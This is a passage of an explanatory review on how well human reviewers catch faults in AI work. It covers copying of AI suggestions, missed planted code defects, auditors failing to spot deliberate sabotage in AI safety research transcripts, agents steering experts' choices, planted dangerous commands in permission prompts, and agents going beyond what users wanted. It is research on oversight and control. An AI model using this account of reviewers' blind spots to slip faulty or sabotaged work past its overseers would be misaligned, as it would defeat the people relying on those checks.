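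Professionals also copy AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, which gave the product a good reputation, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

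If the mammograms with correct and wrong suggestions were equally hard, the copying rate is the radiologists' accuracy with correct suggestions minus their accuracy with wrong ones. A copied rating is right only when the suggestion is, while an independent rating is equally likely to be right in both cases. By this measure, the inexperienced radiologists copied 60% of the time and the very experienced ones 37%.

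Modellers should not assume that every reviewer over-trusts AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If a radiologist's judgment and an AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow on an X-ray, they share the same evidence. A radiologist who counts it twice can become too confident when they agree with the AI, while still ignoring the AI too often when they disagree.

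### Following an agent when neither option is wrong

Much expert work consists of choices with more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make these choices themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 people experienced in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what.

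In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. They estimated how much an advisory programme raised farms' productivity, then recommended whether to expand or end it. This involved four methodological decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to stay honest and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

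Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Copying the agent on 72% of decisions and choosing at random on the rest would give the same rate.

KIberblick reports that on 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, and it is reasonable for someone with no opinion to accept a sound argument. But of the participants who had already taken a side and then heard the agent disagree, 60% switched. The agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points.

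The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect of 17 points (p = 0.069). The earlier choices seem to have strongly influenced the recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based on the randomly assigned leans on the analytical decisions were correct for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A reviewer who inspects only the final recommendation may therefore be looking after the important decisions have already been made.

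The participants' explanations would not have revealed this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. So a signed justification is poor evidence that a reviewer checked the work independently, even when the reviewer is sincere.

The agent was still useful. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious methodological or coding flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might get worse analyses.

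The experiment used a single task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of participants had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The most obvious objection is that ordinary agents have no hidden instruction to take a side, but they have leanings too. KIberblick reports that an agent without such an instruction chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

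An evaluator cannot use the 86% to calculate an escape rate, because there was no fault to catch. It is relevant to protocols with two reviewers, because reviewers who work with the same model are likely to lean the same way, so their misses cannot be treated as independent.

### Skill, time and alertness

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that a failed check and a comment made obvious. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the supplied checks but broke a task requirement. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

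Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known outcome. They went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 cases, but in 23 of those they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two defects by manually inspecting and editing the code.

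In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund reveals the error because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example may not. Many participants were evidently active but did not know what to test, and vigilance experiments rarely include this kind of miss.

Catch rates ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task, so the overall rate of 39% depends as much on the mix of defects as on the reviewers. A simulated reviewer with one catch rate for all code would not reproduce this ninefold difference between tasks.

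#### Skill

Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner figure is only 2 of 12 tasks from six people, and the advanced figure is 8 of 14 from seven. Even if every task is treated as independent, the data are compatible with rates from about 2% to 48% for beginners and 29% to 82% for advanced programmers. Dratsch's results with radiologists support the direction of the difference, but its size is uncertain.

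People who often delegated long tasks to an AI agent did not fix detectably more defects than people who rarely did. Experience with agents apparently does little to make up for not knowing how to program.

The measure covers only the planted defects, so it cannot show whether advanced programmers were better at telling sound code from faulty code or just more suspicious of all code.

#### Time

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Spending longer may have helped them succeed, but success may also have lengthened the task, because someone who finds a defect has to repair it and test the repair. These averages therefore don't show how the catch rate changes with each extra minute.

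Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary deadlines, so it does not measure the effect of being rushed.

The researchers also looked for outward signs of careful review. On tasks where participants resolved a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on the others, probably because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed, cursor movement, heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

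Confidence was no better as a guide, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 misses. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when each person's rating was compared with their usual one. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they resolved, though finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

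#### Alertness after a failure

When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 cases (9.1%). One success from the agent may have been enough to make people relax again.

The evidence is thin because only six people produced those 11 results. If several of them were weak programmers, the gap would be weak evidence about alertness. Across all task orders, participants caught about two in five silent defects, whether they saw the round's visible failure before or after the defect. The difference between 50% and 9.1% remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

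### Reviewers who expect faults

Reviewers may do badly because they don't expect a fault or don't have enough time to look for one. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that largely removed these obstacles. In it, 25 auditors with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety carried out 104 audits of 22 research transcripts. The auditors knew that each transcript had a 50% chance of containing deliberate sabotage. They had up to 90 minutes of active work per transcript, could use AI tools and rerun the code, and learned the right answer after each audit.

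The auditors estimated how likely sabotage was, so the researchers could calculate how often they would flag faulty and sound transcripts at different thresholds for objecting. At one threshold, the auditors detected 51% of the faulty transcripts and flagged 31% of the sound ones. At a lower threshold, they detected 82% of the faulty transcripts but flagged 73% of the sound ones.

These pairs of rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.5 and 0.3. With sensitivity this low, most objections would be false when faults are rare.

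Another measure is the chance that an auditor reported more suspicion in a randomly chosen audit of a faulty transcript than in one of a sound transcript. This chance was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, and guessing would give 0.5. The auditors may have been no better than chance, or moderately good. The figure rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90, but the change is too uncertain to show that the extra hour helped.

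A reviewer who knew the transcripts contained deliberate faults, and who had time and no other work, still had great difficulty finding them. All the faults came from one researcher who was trying to avoid detection, so the rates should not be applied to honest mistakes. But they are another reason not to assume, as Turan's formula does, that a fresh reviewer is perfect.

### Attempts to make people check better

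A common proposal is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They call the 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

Each participant classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants read in the instructions that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the trial, its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before listening. The others had to listen and give their own verdict first, and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

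Participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Every AI verdict in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58.3% of the AI's errors there. Those who judged before seeing the AI's verdict caught 52.1%, and those who saw the verdict first caught 64.6%. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so this gap could be chance, and the trial does not establish that judging first does harm. It also showed no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted.

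Judging first didn't help because people then changed right answers to wrong ones. Their first verdicts stayed about as accurate throughout, so they could still judge by ear, but their confidence in those verdicts fell as the AI got worse. Apparently, many doubted themselves when they and the AI disagreed.

The disagreements should have been hard to overlook. A physician who was right about 80% of recordings, and whose errors were unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three of the first ten recordings and eight of the last ten. But only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly whether the system had changed.

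In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. This was meant as a further clue that something had gone wrong, but it may also have confused people. Ten recordings per block also gave them little time to revise their opinion of a machine. Still, Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment provides some support for the result, since most of the analysts who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. KIberblick advises readers to write down their own inclination before they consult an agent. That takes little effort, but there is not much evidence that it protects them.

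Another proposal is to show people the case for each possible answer. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, this improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. Both results are possible because GPT-4 was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. For instance, a 2-point drop in accuracy on the rest would cancel out a 6-point gain on that quarter. An evaluator who cares more about missed errors than false alarms might accept that tradeoff.

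Results were less encouraging when raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right. Of the raters who chose a candidate, only 11% chose the right one on a test of recognising when a model is lying, and 16% did on a test about values. Choosing at random would have been right about a third of the time. Raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so that answer must have looked more convincing to them for some other reason. Showing alternatives does little good if the wrong answer is written more persuasively or if people share the model's mistake.

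Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of a question to people. On one collection of questions about different cultures, however, it filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in every part. The raters mostly reviewed its answers, which the method was meant to avoid.

Feedback has had better results so far. After the first round of three solutions, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how they had done. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 27.8% in that round to 51.4% in the second round of three. Participants did not check more often, but they recognised defects more often and aimed their tests somewhat better. Every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise. One participant also said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People who suspect a trap will look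 for one, and it is unclear how long they would keep looking in a job where most of the code is sound.

A protocol can also prevent copying by collecting the human verdict without showing the AI's, then combining the two. On 12.7% of questions, Shi and colleagues' unaided groups were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tested rules for choosing between person and AI in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings, but even the best rule in each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

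### Weaknesses ready for a model

Over-trust is the best measured of these weaknesses. For each experiment with suitable figures, the copying model gives the rate at which participants copied the AI. In the heart-sound trial, for example, the AI's accuracy fell by 90 points between the first and last blocks, and the participants' accuracy fell by 23. They therefore copied the AI about 26% of the time (23/90), assuming that the two blocks were equally hard and that participants copied at a steady rate.

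| People | Task | Copying rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and medical students | Heart sounds | 26% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammograms | 37% |
| Online raters, in groups of three | Mixed safety tasks | 40% to 44% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammograms | 60% |
| Analysts | Choices with no right answer | 72% |

A simulated reviewer can directly use the rate at which people copy the AI. If a reviewer would catch 84% of faults and wrongly flag 16% of sound items, but copies the AI 40% of the time, both figures shrink by 40%, to about 50% and 10%. Lapses of attention produce the same pattern, so an evaluator cannot tell from a drop in both rates whether copying or inattention is responsible.

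No single rate in the table is right for a new kind of work. A sensible test would try several rates between 25% and 60%, and also zero, because the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues showed the opposite tendency. None of the rates comes from people approving an agent's commands in the middle of their own work, which a separate blind trial studies.

The evidence supports modeling the effect of reviewers' skill only as a wide range that includes zero. Better-qualified people resisted errors more in the programming experiment and among Dratsch's radiologists, though even the best missed many. But Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect their results, and according to IT之家, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence on the analysts. How hard a fault is to catch deserves at least as much attention as skill, since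 catch rates in *Looks Fine to Me* varied more between tasks than between levels of programming ability.

These experiments don't yet support modeling the effect of hurry on reviewers, because none of them randomly assigned people different amounts of time and measured both catches and false alarms. The loss of alertness after a single success could be included as an optional setting, but a result from six people should not determine which protocol an evaluator recommends.

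These experiments don't provide data for a fatigue curve either. Most used short sessions. In the programming experiment, people did better in the second half, but they had received feedback and practice by then, so the improvement isn't evidence that reviewers don't tire. To model the third hour of a shift, a modeller still has to use the data on mammogram readers or collect new data.

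## Blind tests with planted faults

Many of the people in these experiments knew that some of the AI's work was wrong, or soon guessed it. A blind test measures how reviewers behave without that warning. The tester inserts a known fault into a reviewer's ordinary work, makes sure it can do no harm, does not reveal which behaviour is under study, and records the response. Real faults that a reviewer misses may never be discovered, but the tester knows where every planted fault is and can calculate the share that reviewers catch.

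The idea predates AI agents and airport security. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested it for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Someone who can recognise a fault may still approve the work while thinking about something else. Asking people to find what is wrong with the work would be easier than a blind test, but it would show only whether they can recognise the fault.

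### Code review with and without a warning

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured how much difference a warning makes. They asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code that registered new users for a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code. One copied sensitive account data into an error log. The other protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers gave one group no special instructions. They told the other three to focus on security, and also gave two of those three a checklist.

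| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Only one of the 33 reviewers without instructions (3%) found the logging flaw, compared with 46% of those who were warned. With so few people, the true rate without instructions could be as high as 15%, but chance cannot explain the gap. The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues report for the instruction is a ratio of odds. The detection rate rose about fifteenfold for the logging flaw and threefold for the password flaw. An evaluator who relied on the warned reviewers would estimate that reviewers miss 54% of such logging flaws, when reviewers given an ordinary request missed 97%.

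Reviewers without instructions who missed the logging flaw most often said they had focused on something other than security. One said, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security." Those who missed the password flaw more often lacked the knowledge to see it, and three said finding such things was not their responsibility. Even after a warning, 39% of reviewers without a checklist still missed the password flaw, perhaps because a warning can redirect attention without supplying the missing knowledge. The checklists made no detectable difference, even the short one, which the researchers had tailored to this code and its two flaws.

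The figures count only the planted flaws, so they don't show whether the warned reviewers also objected more often to sound code. The 3% and 21% come from people who knew they were taking part in a study of code review, not from ordinary work. Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 left before the end, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious than most.

### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

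Anthropic's August 2026 trial used a task much closer to the one that users of a coding agent face. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

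The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and the testers refused only 6 of those it allowed. The sample is large enough that chance is a minor concern, with a 95% interval for the human rate of about 12% to 16%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate did not change with session length.

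The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to people working on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter, in which case approving the command was reasonable. They also knew less about the project than its owner would, such as which folder holds a week of work. The trial may therefore understate how often users catch a dangerous command. It may also overstate it, because people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and because the planted command was clearly dangerous, while many harmful commands look routine. The trial provides no way to tell which of these effects is larger.

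Because each tester saw only one planted command, the trial also cannot show how reviewers differ. The 13.6% refusal rate could mean that every tester had that chance of refusing, or that about one tester in seven always refused and the rest never did. If an agent proposed five dangerous commands to the same user, the chance that the user would approve all five is 48% (0.864⁵) in the first case and 86% in the second. Planting two or three commands per tester would have helped to distinguish the cases, although seeing one might have made testers more suspicious of the next.

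#### The fall over a session

The drop from 17% to 5% may be due to fatigue or habit, but it could also occur because testers who read each command carefully get through fewer prompts, so fewer of them reach a command planted after 50 prompts. Suppose a third of the testers are careful and refuse 40% of dangerous commands, while the rest refuse 5%. Early in the session, with both groups present, the average refusal rate is about 17%. If only the careless testers reach the fiftieth prompt, the average falls to 5% even though no one's behavior has changed.

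To rule this out, the vendor would have to place the planted command at a random position and compare testers who completed the same number of prompts. Anthropic's article does not describe such a comparison. Even if individual testers did get worse, fatigue may not have been the cause. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and a break would not change that expectation.

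The trial also lacks a false-alarm rate for the testers. According to Anthropic, people reject about 3% of permission prompts in real use. If the testers rejected sound commands at that rate throughout, their d′ would be about 0.9 early in a session and 0.2 after 50 prompts. Late in the session, they would reject a clearly dangerous command only slightly more often than a sound one. However, the 3% comes from other people doing other work, and the testers' own rate may have fallen during the session.

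#### The company's interest in the result

Anthropic published the trial in the article that announced the automated check as the default for new sessions, so the result supports a product launch. The vendor recorded the human decisions, which gives some protection against bias. Still, clearly dangerous commands are an easy test for software built to block destructive actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported a harder test, in which the check missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With a sample of 52, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, a range that includes the trial's 11%. Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch actions of this kind.

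The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that people who are constantly asked for approval will not give it safely, and pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

These objections cast more doubt on the 13.6% catch rate than on the finding that the check outperformed people. If people caught three times as many clearly dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss 59% of them. They would have to catch six and a half times as many to match the check. An evaluator can therefore be confident that a user who has to approve a stream of commands is far from an ideal reviewer, but should treat 13.6% as one of several plausible catch rates. The evidence that the catch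 rate falls over a session is weaker, since the fall may partly reflect which testers got that far.

### Covert tests at airports

Airport authorities have planted faults for decades. In a covert test, an undercover tester tries to take a weapon or a mock explosive through a security checkpoint. American screeners missed 13% of the test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to a government report reprinted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2001). The later figure comes from 2,419 tests that the Federal Aviation Administration carried out at major airports, which GAO's *Aviation Security* (1987) summarises. (GAO is the audit agency of the US Congress.)

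GAO found that detection rates at 28 major airports varied widely around the average, from 34% to 99%. Skill may account for only part of the range. Screeners at some airports knew the inspectors by sight, and the aviation authority acknowledged that a high detection rate might mean the screeners had recognised the tester. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000) lists rapid turnover, often above 100% a year at large airports, among the reasons screeners missed dangerous objects.

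Since 1997, the authorities have kept the results secret, and most later figures come from leaks. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got through in 67 of 70 tests. In 2017, ABC News reported that screeners had failed more than half of a new round of tests. A source who knew the results said a failure rate of 80% was roughly right.

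Inspector General Roth, whose office ran the 2015 tests, testified that they measured the checkpoint as a whole and exposed failures in technology and procedures as well as human error. The detection rate of 3 in 70, about 4%, is therefore not the screeners' catch rate, since a screener cannot reject an object that the equipment never shows. The 67 in 70 is an escape rate for the whole checkpoint, and we cannot calculate how often people missed the objects without knowing how many reached a person's attention.

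#### Local tests and independent tests

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which now runs American checkpoints, also had local staff carry out about 6,500 covert tests a year. In 2015, it hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports. At most of them, screeners did worse on the contractor's tests than on the local ones, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise, and that some had to borrow staff from other government agencies. The gap between local and contractor results narrowed after the TSA began discussing the contractor's findings with airport managers more often.

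GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared about 15,600 tests of airport screeners, some run by local TSA teams and others by teams from TSA headquarters. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three half-year periods, and the difference was larger than the TSA's own standard allowed. For checked baggage, the two kinds of team got results close enough to meet that standard. GAO's staff also watched some tests in person, and screeners passed all the local ones but failed many of those run by headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during a test. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag.

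The TSA's inspection office takes more care to keep its tests secret. It tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because it has found no reliable way to stop news of the tests from spreading. It also discards results from officers who have encountered the same test item before.

A covert test shows that something was missed but not why. TSA testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or giving a procedure too little importance. GAO found that headquarters testers chose one of the three by default after ruling out the other two.

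Outsiders cannot tell whether American screeners have improved since 2017 because the Department of Homeland Security classifies detection rates and the weaknesses the tests expose. GAO had to omit even the permitted gap between local and headquarters results. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026), the latest undercover audit is also classified, and the TSA had not responded to it after five months.

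### False weapons on the screen

Covert tests need people and props, so airports get only a few results for each screener. Threat image projection produces many more. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener is supposed to press a button. The system then shows at once whether it had added the threat. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture.

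*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. False threats appeared on 2.9% of bags. In 1,184 covert tests with real objects at the same airport, screeners caught 79% on average.

Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the projected-image score raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half. But screeners caught projected images at a higher rate than real objects, so a score of 90% on the images does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of real weapons. Tests that plant artificial faults in an AI agent's work are likely to have the same problem. They may rank reviewers correctly and still overstate every reviewer's catch rate.

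The difficulty of the fault affected detection even more than who the screener was. Under one set of conditions, the fitted model implies that an average screener would catch 82% of guns in the easiest covert tests, 61% in the middle group and 35% in the hardest. A single figure such as 79% therefore depends on the mix of tests the airport chose, just as the rate in *Looks Fine to Me* depended on its mix of programming defects.

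Measuring one person reliably takes many planted faults. With about 100 images per screener, the reliability of the scores was 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was noise. That is adequate for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. Screeners saw an average of 345 images in half a year.

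#### What feedback did

Screeners received feedback after every response, and their average catch rate on projected images rose over the four years. It was below 90% for the first two and a half years and eventually became so high that the best screeners were hard to tell apart. Practice and feedback are the most obvious explanation, but some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the pictures. Screeners saw an average of about 1,650 projected images each, drawn from two collections of roughly 1,000, and the airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two effects, and they had no comparison group without feedback.

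The researchers could not calculate sensitivity or a criterion because the system did not record false alarms separately. It recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray.

These data can also show changes within a shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a Swiss security research centre's newsletter, describes a study of projected images in which the catch rate under high workload had dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on. This early loss is small compared with Mackworth's clock, and it comes from professionals at work. American results are unavailable for comparison because the TSA keeps the scores and the target score secret. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to headquarters.

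### Faults that keep reviewers alert

The TSA uses projected images to measure its screeners, keep them attentive and remind them what rare threats look like. The reasoning is that people miss more threats when threats are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and planted examples make them less rare. In a simulation of camera surveillance described in FMLink's *Training with repeated rare events could improve security screening* (2013), people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours.

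The threshold formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 sees one faulty command in a thousand, and the stakes are 99 times as high for a faulty command as for a sound one. The best threshold is then about 2.2, at which the reviewer catches 44% of faults and wrongly flags 1.6% of sound commands. If nine of every thousand sound commands are replaced with planted faults, and the reviewer takes these as seriously as real ones, faults become ten times as common, the best threshold drops to 1, and the catch rate rises to 84%.

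The same change raises the false alarm rate to 16%, so the reviewer would needlessly stop about 157 of every thousand commands, up from 16. Only the reviewer's criterion has changed. Feedback and practice might also improve sensitivity, but adding faults alone would not necessarily do so.

The gain in this example also lasts only as long as the company keeps planting faults. If it plants them for a month, measures a catch rate of 84% and then stops, the catch rate for real faults will drift back toward 44% as the reviewer adjusts. A safety estimate based on that month would be far too optimistic. The company can either keep planting faults for as long as it relies on the figure, or plant so few that they hardly affect what reviewers expect.

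The second option is slow because estimating one reviewer's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted faults. For someone who approves 100 commands a day, this would take about four years at one planted fault per thousand commands. At the European airport's rate of 2.9%, it would take seven weeks, but by then the planted faults would be a noticeable part of the job. Anthropic avoided this dilemma by planting one command for each of 1,053 people. This leaves expectations almost unchanged and gives a precise average, but it reveals very little about any individual.

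A planted code defect that a reviewer approves is a real defect in the program until someone removes it, so the tester has to record every one and stop it before release. This problem need not arise with a planted command, which can be a harmless line of text, or with a false gun, which an X-ray machine can remove at once.

### When reviewers recognise the tests

A reviewer who recognises a planted fault will usually reject it, whatever they do with real ones. If reviewers recognise a share *s* of the tests and catch all of those, then

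$$\text{measured catch rate} = s + (1 - s) \times \text{true catch rate}$$

If reviewers have a true catch rate of 50% but recognise one test in three, their measured rate rises to 67%. That share is plausible. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of projected images to look unrealistic. Some said they could sometimes identify a projected image because it looked artificial, although people don't always recognise an odd-looking image as a projected one.

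In crime laboratories, the share can be much lower. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* explains that the usual proficiency tests have limited value because analysts know they are being tested, so the laboratory learns little about how its whole system performs on an ordinary day. From 2015, the forensic laboratory in Houston therefore submitted test samples that looked like real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory completed 901 of these tests by 2018 and that analysts recognized only 51. At that rate, recognition would raise a true catch rate of 50% to no more than 53%. Because the laboratory recorded which tests were recognized, it could also leave those 51 out of its results.

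Recognizing tests can lead reviewers to miss real threats, as well as spoil the measurement. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may treat the absence of a test message as an all-clear. A screener might flag a bag, learn that the system added no image, and wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A user who refuses an agent's command and sees no test message could make the same mistake and approve the command when the agent asks again. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests with real objects, which remind screeners that a threat can be in the bag itself.

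Reviewers can know that a testing programme exists without being able to recognise individual tests. Analysts at the Houston laboratory know that 5% of their cases are tests, but not which ones, according to a Duke Law post by a member of the laboratory's board. The bonus scheme that Yin and colleagues propose needs the same arrangement. Reviewers who know about the tests will probably be more careful than those who don't. Their catch rate is the right one to use for an organisation that plans to keep testing permanently.

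## Records from deployed systems and the loss of skill

A company that plants no faults can still study its logs, which record what users approved and rejected in their own work. Logs cover far more decisions than any trial, but they don't show which approved actions were faulty, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from the logs alone.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate is poor evidence of it, because most requests are probably safe and should be approved. If 1% of requests were unsafe, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99%, which is more than real users do.

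The share of requests that users reject depends on the share of faulty requests p, the catch rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

$$\text{rejection rate} = pH + (1-p)F$$

Suppose again that 1% of requests are faulty. Someone who catches every fault and wrongly rejects 2% of sound requests rejects about 3% overall, and so does someone who catches no faults and wrongly rejects 3% of sound requests. Their logs would show nearly the same approval rate. An approval rate can set an upper limit on the catch rate only with a separate estimate of how common faults are. If 10% of requests were faulty, for instance, users who reject 3% of all requests could be catching at most 30% of the faulty ones.

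Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93% in an earlier article, so the share of rejected prompts has apparently fallen by more than half. Either careless users or a better agent would produce that change, and reading times would help to distinguish the two explanations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes checking whether users spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, and whether they still take longer over complicated actions.

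Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. The rejections do show that users don't approve everything, but a rejected plan may not contain a fault. The user may simply want a different approach, which is easy to ask for before the work has begun. Reviewing a plan also gives protection only if the agent then follows it.

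Many commands never reach a reviewer. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed.

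These settings lower the share of faults shown to the reviewer, which is the other factor in the escape rate. If faults were spread evenly over sessions and a quarter of sessions showed no prompts, 25% of faults would escape even if the reviewer caught every fault in the other sessions. The share of serious harm may be smaller, because some of the sessions without prompts probably run in disposable environments where an agent can do little damage. The settings also make the 97% harder to interpret, because it leaves out routine commands that users have already exempted and the decisions of people who have turned prompts off, perhaps because they were the most tired of them.

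### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and under its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and included only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live company database, for example, counts as a 7.

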